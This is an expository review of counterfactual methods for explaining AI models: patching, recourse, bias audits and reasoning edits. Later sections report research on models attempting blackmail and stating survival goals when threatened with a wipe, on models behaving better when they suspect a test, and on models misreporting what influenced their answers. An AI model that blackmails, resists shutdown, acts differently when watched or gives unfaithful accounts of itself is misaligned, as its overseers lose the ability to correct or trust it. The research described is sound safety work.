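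*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a limit on the map, any algorithm can match any network that solves the same task. The proof mainly assumes that no two inputs produce the same activation in any layer, and that every layer has, for each possible output, an activation that produces it. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table that supplies all the information about the algorithm. The activation identifies the input, the algorithm determines what the output should be after the swap, and the map converts the swapped coordinates into an activation that produces that output.

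Experiments supported this, even in networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues searched untrained language models with random weights for an algorithm that solves the names task. With a flexible map, the patches had the predicted effect 100% of the time, so a perfect match found with such a map is not evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

### Narrowing the choices

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify the restriction in general, because other research indicates that networks store some information non-linearly. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, one team made large gains by using non-linear maps.

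Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* trained one on Pythia-1B with a false rule of English, in which men take singular verbs and women take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). The map combined a direction that separates male from female subjects with an unrelated direction that controls the verb. Swapping along the combined direction then changed the verb as the false rule predicts. The paper proves that a linear map can do this whenever the two directions separate the activations cleanly enough, and that a rotation can too under stricter conditions.

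The same thing happened with a more plausible rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. Researchers seemed to find this step in Llama-3.1-8B with a linear map, because patching in "no carry" changed the answer from 91 to 81. Yet when they deleted the two dimensions the map identified, accuracy on such sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components may have compensated, but the model probably doesn't use those dimensions to carry.

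Testing on new material catches some false matches. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible map on names not in its training data, it mostly failed, as a lookup table would. The competition's names task also used new names in its final test. Huang recommends comparing a head's effect with those of randomly chosen heads, on examples not used to select it. In Huang's test, the five selected heads had a larger average effect than nearly all of 1,000 random sets.

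Researchers can also keep the patched states natural, either with a penalty like those used by Grant and colleagues and by Liu and Chen, or by taking replacements from closely matched inputs. Grant and colleagues also want researchers to report how far their patches depart from natural activations and to repeat the patches in different contexts. These precautions lower the risk of a false result, but a wrong route can still go undetected, as in Liu and Chen's hardest cases.

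When no single choice is clearly right, researchers can report the results of several. If the screener still outputs "no" when the head's output is replaced with zero, its mean, its optimal constant, or its values from a hundred matched profiles, the lawyer's question has a determinate answer for practical purposes. If the answers differ, the lawyer needs to see which replacement produced each one, because "without this head" could refer to any of these experiments.

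## Changing the input

If an operator changes "three years of experience" to "six years" in a rejected profile and reruns the screener, they find out what the model outputs for the edited text. The applicant may instead want to know whether they would have got through if they had really worked for six years. With three more years of work, they might also have had a more senior title, a different employer and a better reference, so the profile they would have sent in could differ from the edited one in many places.

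Let f be the network with its settings and seed, x the actual profile, and x′ an edited one. The question "What does the model output on this altered input?" is about f(x′), which the operator can find by rerunning the network. The question "What would the model have decided if the applicant had been different?" is about f(X(a)), where X(a) is the profile the applicant would have submitted if some fact a about their life had been different. The operator can run f on any profile, but running it doesn't reveal X(a). Because X(a) depends on a person, who lived only once, Dawid's objection applies to it just as it does to patients.

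Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, similarly distinguishes between what caused a model's output, how the facts behind its inputs affect each other, and what a person can change. People who explain automated decisions often confuse the three.

### The nearest input that changes the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have changed an automated decision. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that it would have lent to them if they had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. Shmueli and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2014 that looked for words whose removal from a website would stop a program from labeling the site as adult content.

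Wachter and colleagues treat the search as an optimization problem. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Their method holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for the x′ that minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered input, y′ is the score the person wants, and d measures how far the altered input is from the real one. The program raises λ, the penalty for missing the target, until the score is close enough to y′. For the distance, they suggest

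d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it lets a feature that varies a lot between people move further at the same cost. Adding up plain differences, instead of their squares, tends to put the whole change into a few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

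The answer can depend on how distance is measured. Suppose a bank approves a loan when income + 5 × savings is at least 50, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. It refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 2, who scores 40. Either 10 more income or 2 more savings would have been enough. In dollars, the change in savings is smaller. But incomes usually vary more than savings. If the typical spreads are 20 for income and 2 for savings, the change in income is smaller relative to its spread, at half a spread compared with a full one for savings. Squaring the scaled differences gives a third answer, because squares favor small changes to both features over a large change to one.

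| How the bank measures distance | Extra income | Extra savings |
|---|---|---|
| Raw amounts, added | 0 | 2 |
| Amounts divided by their spreads, added | 10 | 0 |
| Amounts divided by their spreads, squared and added | 8 | 0.4 |

Running the rule on each of the three altered applications gives a score of exactly 50, so the bank could truthfully give the applicant any of them.

Wachter and colleagues saw the same thing in a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One student, predicted to do slightly better than average, had a grade-point average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With raw squared distances, the nearest change lowered the grade-point average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With the distance they recommend, the grade-point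 average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34. They left the choice of distance to people who know the particular case, and suggested that several varied counterfactuals will often help a person more than the nearest one alone.

A person may learn little about the rule even from several counterfactuals. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue that a satisfactory explanation needs both counterfactuals and an equation that supports them. An applicant who knows only that an income of 40 would have been enough needs the bank's formula to work out that an income of 35 with savings of 3 would have been enough too.

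### When changing one feature changes another

Income affects savings. Suppose each extra 10 of income also adds 1 to savings. A raise of r then adds r points directly and r/2 through savings. The applicant needs 10 more points, so 1.5r = 10 and r is about 6.7. The nearest-input search gave 10, which is 50% more. Rerunning the bank's rule on an edited application would not have exposed the mistake. With an income of 36.7 and the old savings, the application scores 46.7 and the rule rejects it, but a person who really got that raise would have savings of 2.7 and a score of 50. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a modest change fails if the features are treated as independent and succeeds once the calculation includes their effects on each other.

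The mistake can also hurt the applicant. Suppose they are advised to add 2 to their savings and do so by selling a van, which loses them 1 a year in earnings from delivery work. Their score is now 29 + 20 = 49, and the bank refuses them again.

*Recourse* is researchers' term for a set of steps that would get a person a better decision. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) gives the conditions under which a nearest counterfactual also works as recourse. Either changing one feature must have no effect on the others, or the person must hold all the others fixed while making the change, which few people can do with their finances.

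The obvious remedy is a structural causal model of the applicant's circumstances, but that brings back the guesswork that knowing the network's code had removed. If 10 more income brings only 0.5 in savings, the applicant who was counting on 6.7 scores 48.3 and fails. A wrong causal model can recommend useless actions, according to *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020). One of the paper's solutions is to estimate how an action turns out for people similar to the applicant, which replaces the counterfactual question with an interventional one. The method in *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci, 2022) doesn't need a full causal model, because it learns from data how other features vary with the ones a person might change. But these patterns may not predict the effect of a change, since people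 with higher incomes may have more savings for reasons that a raise wouldn't reproduce.

Even a correct causal model doesn't settle how the changed fact would have come about. Most methods treat it as a "small miracle" that breaks the causal laws at one point and leaves the past alone. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2023) develops an alternative that keeps every causal law intact and traces the difference back to earlier conditions. But the words "if you had earned 40" don't specify which earlier conditions would have been different. Perhaps the applicant would have started the job five years sooner and had years of extra savings, or perhaps they would have paid for another degree and had no extra savings.

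Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignores all this. They defended it by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that one important use of counterfactual explanations is to help people find errors in their records. If a clerk typed 30 where the applicant had written 40, correcting the entry changes nothing else in the file. The edited input is then the one the bank should have had, so rerunning the network on it fully answers the applicant's question.

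### Impossible inputs and tied answers

An unrestricted search can produce an input that could not describe a real person. In the law-school experiment, the search using raw distances produced a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues prevented such race values by forcing race to be 0 or 1. In another experiment, they kept every variable within the range of the training data.

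Images are harder to repair. Researchers can change a picture so slightly that people barely notice and still get a completely different label from the network. These images seem to lie just outside the space of real ones, and Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. Editing text can cause a similar problem. For example, an edited profile might list six years of experience above jobs that add up to three. The screener's output for that profile is a fact about the screener, but it gives the applicant little information about how the screener would treat a real candidate with six years of experience.

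Ties are a separate difficulty. If the spreads in the loan example were 10 and 2, adding 10 to income would be as near as adding 2 to savings, and so would every mixture of the two, such as adding 5 to income and 1 to savings. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) handles ties in Lewis's way, by requiring the claim to hold in all the closest worlds, and measures distance by the number of features that change. Its example can be recast as a loan rule that approves anyone who has either a guarantor or both a job and collateral. The applicant has only a job. Adding collateral or adding a guarantor takes one change each, so the explanation has to mention both: "If you had had collateral or a guarantor, the bank would have approved the loan."

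With many features, such a list can grow exponentially, and with continuous ones it can be infinite. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose a *conjunctive* explanation, which doesn't need a distance. It specifies which features to change and which to keep, so that the new decision follows whatever values the other features take. In the example, a guarantor secures approval regardless of anything else, while collateral secures it provided the applicant keeps the job. In their experiments on neural networks and tree-based models, these explanations generally changed no more features than those from popular methods that return a single altered input. A decision can still have several conjunctive explanations, and someone has to choose which to give the applicant.

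### The model may have changed

An applicant who gets a raise and applies again may be assessed by a different model, because companies retrain. Many networks can fit the same data about equally well but disagree about particular people, which is called *model multiplicity*. Retraining doesn't affect questions about a past decision, as long as the operator saved the weights, but it matters a great deal for recourse, which is advice about future decisions.

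Black, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measured the problem on networks for tasks such as credit scoring. They found altered inputs that got the desired result from one network, then tried them on other networks that differed only in the random seed or in a single training example. In the worst case, the altered inputs failed 94% of the time.

Earlier work on simpler models suggested aiming further past the threshold. This is sensible for the loan rule, since an applicant who reaches a score of 60 will probably still be approved after a small revision of the formula. But a deep network can have many boundaries between "yes" and "no", and Black and colleagues proved that moving away from one can bring an input closer to another. Their method looks for inputs where the network is confident and its output changes slowly in every direction. These inputs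 were much more likely to keep their classification after retraining, though they were modestly farther from the original input.

Replacing a model with a newer one can reverse the answer to a counterfactual question. Gao and colleagues tested three generations of OpenAI models on the same pairs of profiles. GPT-3.5-turbo favored White-named candidates, GPT-4o-mini favored Black-named ones by 0.61 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap. The question "Would another name have helped me?" therefore has a determinate answer only if it specifies both the name and the model version. Ignatiev and colleagues' guarantees also hold only for one fixed model.

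To give dependable advice, a bank could train several versions of its model with different random seeds and run the altered application through all of them. If every version approves it, the question of whether the change would lead to approval has a determinate answer across the models the bank might plausibly use. The effect of changing the training data is a separate question.

### A different name, or a different sex or race

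A name swap is about as clean as an input change can be. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender. It treats these labels as shorthand for what the names signal, which may differ from the demographics of people with those names.

Results about names don't carry over directly to race or gender, partly because names are only one of the signals in a résumé. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested 620 résumés that had no explicit identifiers and all listed the same languages. The applicants' backgrounds could still be inferred from the remaining prose, with an overall recovery rate of 0.757. So a screener that ignores names may still respond to race through the rest of the text. A swapped name may also contradict the other signals, for example when a résumé with the name Greg lists being captain of a women's chess team.

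The wording of the test matters too. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and preferences for a certain order were comparable to the demographic effects under study. Gao and colleagues showed their models one candidate at a time, so the order of candidates could not affect the results, but a different prompt might still have produced different gaps.

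Testing some definitions of fairness takes more than a name swap. Wachter and colleagues mention a definition by Matt Kusner and colleagues under which a decision is fair only if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another race or sex. Whether a decision meets this definition depends on f(X(a)), so checking it requires an account of what else about the person would have been different.

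Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, doubt that such an account makes sense. They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but within departments women were admitted at about the same rate as men or a slightly higher one. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with few places relative to applicants. Pearl draws two routes from sex to admission, one through the choice of department and one direct, and interprets the direct one as intentional discrimination. To isolate it, an analyst keeps the department fixed and changes only the applicant's sex.

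This relies on *modularity*, the assumption that one part of a causal model can change while the rest keeps working as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories aren't modular. They see sex as a social status that consists partly of facts like mostly men applying to study math. Pearl's diagram instead treats that fact as an effect of a separate trait. They compare this with religion. Belief in the resurrection is part of what being Catholic means, so it is neither a cause nor an effect of being Catholic. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a temple, a modular model would treat Catholicism as otherwise unchanged. In their view, the switch would change what Catholicism is, just as taking a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves something that is no longer water.

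They also think that the social facts explain why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and unkind, but this isn't the kind of wrong people object to in sex discrimination. It would become that kind of wrong if society steered people with attached earlobes into certain subjects and careers. A counterfactual that removes all such patterns to ask about "sex alone" therefore leaves out the social facts that made the question important.

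This argument differs from the earlier doubt about whether anyone can manipulate race or sex, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) sums up in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Pearl, Woodward and the philosopher Clark Glymour reply that something can be a cause even if practical limits prevent anyone from manipulating it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that an experimenter can easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and observe the response, but they deny that the result isolates the effect of Catholicism. They extend this criticism to most interpretations of the classic résumé audits.

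A network's input is modular whether or not society is, because an operator can change the name without changing the rest of the input or any associations the network has learned between women and math. The answer to "what would the screener have output for Greg?" therefore doesn't depend on a theory of what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is a serious objection to the next step, which is inferring the effect of the person's sex from the effect of the name. An auditor who changes only the name and makes that inference has assumed that the chess team isn't part of what it means for Emily to be a woman.

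The auditor can at least make the decision visible by testing several edited versions: one that changes only the name, one that changes the name and the team, and one fully rewritten by someone who knows how men in Emily's position describe themselves. If the screener rejects all three, the answer is a determinate no.

The nearest-input search can also provide evidence that a prediction depended on race, but not that it was independent of race. In the law-school experiment, the nearest changes for the Black students included changing their race to white. Changing race adds to the distance that the search minimizes, so including it indicates that the prediction depended on race. The nearest changes for the white students did not include race. Wachter and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that race was irrelevant to those students' predictions, because each counterfactual describes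 only some of the facts that a decision depends on.

### What an explanation should state

In 2026, *Counterfactuals Without Worlds* argued that many of these explanations are "not false so much as under-specified". An altered input that flips a classifier answers a question about the model. When a company offers it as advice or as grounds for an appeal, it also has to answer questions about what could have been different and for whom. The paper proposes a *counterfactual contract* to go with each explanation. For the loan, the contract might read as follows:

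- The contrast is approval instead of refusal.
- The alternatives are other amounts of income and savings, with everything else in the application unchanged.
- The causal commitment is that each extra 10 of income brings 1 of savings.
- The admissible actions are earning more and saving more, but not borrowing the savings from a relative.
- The bank expects to use the same rule until the end of the year.
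- The bank owes the explanation to the applicant, who will use it to apply again.

Given these terms and a stated distance, "an extra 6.7 of income" follows by arithmetic. The contract doesn't make the causal assumption true, but it shows the applicant what to question if their savings never seem to grow.

European law has so far required less. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of CK, a woman who had been refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone company. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

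The Court held that people subject to such automated decisions have a legally binding right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Wachter and colleagues had written in 2017 that the regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation.

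The Court of Justice of the European Union said that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. Its press release used similarly permissive language. The judgment therefore allows a national court to accept this kind of counterfactual explanation but doesn't require companies to give one.

The wording also fits the narrower of the two questions, since it concerns variations in the data the company used and doesn't mention how CK's life might have gone. The Court also did not say who picks the variations. A bank could satisfy the Court's wording by reporting only that 2 more in savings would have changed its decision, or only that 10 more in income would have, and omit whichever it preferred not to discuss. If a company withholds information as a trade secret, it must still disclose it to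 the regulator or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

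## Changing a model's reasoning or beliefs, and checking its own account

Some screening models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the operator can edit that text as easily as the profile. Suppose the reasoning contains the sentence "The candidate's last job was more senior than this one." A rejected applicant may want to know whether the model would have output "yes" without that sentence.

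The model takes its own reasoning as input when it writes the answer, so changing the reasoning is another way of changing the input. To change a sentence in the reasoning, the operator still has to specify what replaces it and what happens to the text after it. They could delete the sentence and keep everything else, but a later sentence may repeat the point. They could write a replacement by hand and let the model continue from there. Or they could *resample*, which means having the model write that sentence and everything after it again.

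### Which sentences matter

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures of a sentence's importance in 20 solutions to hard math problems. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote the solutions, which averaged 144 sentences each.

- *Forced-answer importance*: stop the model just before the sentence and make it answer at once, 100 times. Do the same just after the sentence, and compare the answers.
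- *Resampling importance*: let the model finish its reasoning 100 times with the sentence in place, and 100 times from just before it.
- *Counterfactual importance*: do the same, but count only the replacement runs where the new sentence means something different. Otherwise the model may simply make the same point in other words.

All three use the *KL divergence* to compare the two sets of answers:

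D = Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of runs that give answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. If a screener answers "no" in 80% of runs with the sentence and 50% without it, D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If the sentence doesn't change the share of any answer, D is 0.

Calculations mattered most by the forced-answer measure, while plans and expressions of doubt mattered most by counterfactual importance. This can happen, for example, in the problem of finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's reasoning initially leads towards 20, because each of the five digits takes four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero isn't counted. Suppose the model writes "Let me check the first digit." If it has to answer immediately, its answer will probably still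 be 20, so the sentence looks unimportant by the forced-answer measure. If it can continue, the same sentence may lead it to 19.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried leaving a sentence in the text but preventing later tokens from attending to it. This is meant to isolate the sentence's direct effect on each later sentence, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. Scores from the two methods had an average correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention may also produce off-distribution activations, which resampling avoids.

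### Hand-written and resampled replacements

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied a scenario in which a model plays a company's email assistant. Emails in the inbox show that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant at 5 p.m. In some runs, the model's reasoning leads it to attempt blackmail.

The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as "But is that ethical?" They wrote some by hand and took others from other models or from a different run of the same model. These insertions barely changed the rate of blackmail. For comparison, they had the model continue many times from the same point and chose continuations that expressed the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had much larger effects, cutting blackmail by up to 100%. A second scenario, about whistleblowing, gave similar results.

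Hand-written and resampled sentences differed less in their effect on the text right after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of hand-written sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones, but it changed its plan after about the same share of each, 64.7% and 67.4%. Many hand-written sentences therefore redirected the reasoning briefly without changing how it ended.

Hand-written edits and resampling give different results on whether doubt would have prevented the blackmail because they test different counterfactuals. A model has no record of who wrote a sentence, so if a researcher typed exactly what the model would have written, the possible continuations and their probabilities would be identical. The different results must therefore come from the wording and how well it fits the context. "What if the model had expressed doubt?" leaves the wording open, much as "What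 if I had had more experience?" leaves the number of years open. A hand-written edit tests one wording, while resampling averages over wordings that the model might plausibly have produced at that point.

An applicant who asks how the model's reasoning might otherwise have gone needs the resampled version. An engineer who plans to insert a fixed warning into every run needs to test that warning, even if the model would never have written it. In both cases, runs with fresh random draws give only a probability. Determining how the original run would have continued requires its original draws and a coupling.

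Models also tend to regenerate ideas that a researcher has removed. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until an idea stopped reappearing, and called the number of rounds its *resilience*. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing them barely changed the outcome (KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Removing plans had a larger effect.

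The result for plans partly follows from how it was measured, because a model that never writes down a plan to blackmail someone will rarely carry one out. The result for self-preservation is more informative, since the model could easily blackmail the executive without mentioning its own survival. But this result concerns only the written sentences, and Macar and colleagues accept that the network's internal state may not match them.

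### Reasoning from one prompt, question from another

A hint can affect a model's answer even if its reasoning never mentions the hint. To find out how, Macar and colleagues added remarks such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to multiple-choice questions. They picked 40 questions where the hint made the suggested wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose one run in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the first part of the reasoning from that run after the same question without the hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

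The more of the reasoning they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint's influence didn't come from any single sentence. The hint also made the model write "Wait", often a sign of second thoughts, 30% less frequently. This experiment is a text version of activation patching, because it combines the question from one condition with the reasoning from another.

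Macar and colleagues also studied a model that screened résumés for an IT job. For eight résumés on which its answers varied from run to run, they compared the reasoning it wrote when the name suggested a Black woman with the reasoning it wrote when the name suggested a White man. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified were among the strongest causes of a "no". Sentences that raised the chance of a "yes" tended to be more common for the group the model favored, though the correlation was only 0.25. By a regression estimate, differences in which kinds of sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average. Pasting the reasoning written for one name after a prompt with the other name would measure this share more directly.

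The opposite experiment keeps the whole response and changes only the prompt. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) fed a model the same response after two versions of a prompt and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. The comparison doesn't depend on a coupling. It shows how the prompt would have changed the probability of each next token if the model had already written the same response up to that point. It doesn't show what the model would have written, because after the first different token the rest of the text could differ too.

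They used this method on two models that judged whether the author of a personal story was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user added that they thought the author was in the wrong. This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. In a sample of 500 responses from each model, a search for explicit mentions of the user's opinion found only 4 for Gemma and 113 for DeepSeek.

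Im and colleagues patched activations from one version into the other to find where the influence traveled. Patching the final question together with filler such as line breaks removed only 16.2% of the difference between the next-token distributions for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, though this was more than twice the effect of patching the same number of random tokens.

### If the model had not taken it for a test

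Developers often test a model's safety in invented situations, where the model may behave better if it recognizes the test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) say they use "aware" loosely and don't mean to compare models with people. Likewise, a model's "belief" that it is in a test can mean just an internal state that occurs with test-like prompts and affects the model's behavior.

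A developer can't ask the model to forget that it is in a test, but can try to change that state by steering, for example by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the chosen direction, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes against the direction. One way to find v is to run the model on "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario" and subtract the second activation from the first. Researchers can also get v from the features of a sparse autoencoder or the weights of a simple classifier trained on activations.

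The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes such an experiment. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model said it suspected a test in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. Anthropic then steered against 14 directions connected with tests, fiction or simulation, one at a time. Steering against any of them made the model mention tests less often. In some cases misbehavior stayed at zero, in most of the others it rose to 1–5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

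The results also depended on the type of scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehavior from zero to a few percent, and whether the model would still have behaved well depended on the steering direction. In a test about financial crimes, misbehavior stayed at zero under every intervention Anthropic tried, so the answer to that question was always the same.

Later results also vary by behavior. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, steering that model against three related directions made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Abdelnabi and Salem changed the weights of three open reasoning models along a test-awareness direction. Pushing towards awareness made the models carry out more harmful tasks when the tasks looked hypothetical. When the tasks looked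 real, the effect differed by model, and pushing Qwen3 *away* from awareness doubled the number of harmful tasks it carried out.

### What random directions can rule out

Steering is unlikely to have caused the misbehavior just by disrupting the model. As a control, Anthropic also steered along ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the others. This reduced mentions of tests by a smaller amount and produced no misbehavior in the 100 scenarios.

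This check can't exclude another possibility Anthropic names, that a direction might combine awareness of tests with something else, such as attention to ethics. Suppose the model has one internal direction for each, at right angles, and the researcher's vector points halfway between them. Pushing against that vector with a strength of 2 lowers the model's activation along each direction by about 1.4. The model stops mentioning tests and also starts to misbehave, even if only the ethics direction affects its behavior. Testing a random direction would not reveal the problem, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions it typically overlaps with any given direction by about 1/64, so the same push would change each activation by only about 0.03.

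Anthropic thinks such a mixture is unlikely because the prompts used to make its vectors don't mention good or bad behavior, but it can't rule this out. A better check would also push against directions for ethics, caution and general competence, to see whether that has the same effect.

Random directions can also affect behavior. In a story-writing experiment described in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along a random direction changed the rate of the outcome under study by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The chosen direction had a much larger effect, but researchers can't infer much about other random directions from one. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely steer a model successfully at a fixed strength but can do so when the strength varies with the context. Successful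 steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the concept the researcher has in mind.

### Several ways not to believe in a test

Even a clean intervention would not determine what the model should believe instead. It could believe the situation is real, have no view on whether it is, or believe it is talking to a customer while someone evaluates the conversation.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show how much this matters. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried to change that belief in several ways. The figures are the percentage of answers that contained the symbol:

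| What the researchers did | Exam questions (MMLU) | Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said nothing about testing | 99.7 | 63.2 | 5.0 |
| Told the model it was an evaluation | 99.9 | 83.3 | 94.3 |
| Told the model it was in deployment | 98.3 | 61.0 | 3.3 |
| Told the model it was not an evaluation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Steered towards deployment | 90.6 | 37.9 | 0.2 |

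"Deployment" had little effect, probably because a company can evaluate a model while customers are using it. "Not an evaluation" directly contradicts the belief, and it almost eliminated the symbol. Steering's effect was between the two. A developer who reports what a model would do "if it thought it was deployed" therefore needs to state how they produced that belief.

The table's results are for a symbol that the model learned in training, so they don't show how much each method would change harmful behavior. Donnelly and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on that question. In one study, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. In another, such edits had little or no effect on the answers of open reasoning models. Hand-written sentences often have little effect, so differences in how the researchers edited the reasoning may partly explain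 the conflict.

Establishing whether a model took a situation for a test is also hard. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Unprompted, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. A model can therefore mention far fewer tests than it is able to recognize, though asking afterwards doesn't reveal whether it had recognized a test while it was answering.

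Reading the model's activations doesn't yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds of tool to predict whether their model would write the symbol. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each had a median AUC between 0.63 and 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. If the model never took a situation for a test, the question "What if it hadn't?" has a trivial answer, and any change after steering must have another cause.

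### Checking what a model says about itself

Many users ask the model to explain its decision. A model that screens job applicants might write that it would have rejected the applicant under any name, or that it relied on a remark from the recruiter. These are counterfactual claims, which users can test by rerunning the model with a different name or without the remark.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that finds odd behavior in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. For the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed "max" and "min" to "a"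 and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no claims about whether an edit would change the behavior. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. They left out edits with effects in between, so their test covers the clearer cases.

Another AI first judged the claims from the conversation alone, then with tools that describe the model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. They usually identified both the edited detail and the behavior, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Training a model to predict how edits would change its own responses worked better. It improved the model's predictions for new cases and for questions with planted hints, which were not in its training. The model could have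 learned general patterns in how models respond to edits, so this improvement doesn't show that it can observe its own workings.

### Did the hint matter?

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, studied whether models correctly report that their answer depended on a user's suggestion, a search result or another outside source. Their method is called CREDIT. To test a source's influence, they remove it from the prompt and sample four new answers:

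- If the original answer matches the source and at most one of the four new answers does, the source was *influential*.
- If the original answer doesn't match the source, or at least three of the new answers do, it was *non-influential*.
- If the original answer matches and exactly two of the new ones do, they leave the case out.

This definition works well when the source makes a large difference. If the model would give the suggested answer only 10% of the time without the suggestion, the test labels a matching answer influential about 95% of the time. But if the model would give that answer half of the time anyway, the test labels it influential 31% of the time, labels it non-influential 31% of the time and leaves the case out 38% of the time, so the label is mostly luck. The label also describes new runs, so it can't settle whether this particular answer would have changed.

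Zhou and colleagues scored models by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of influential sources that a model credits and the share of non-influential sources that it leaves out. Guessing gives 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them credited only 1–31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

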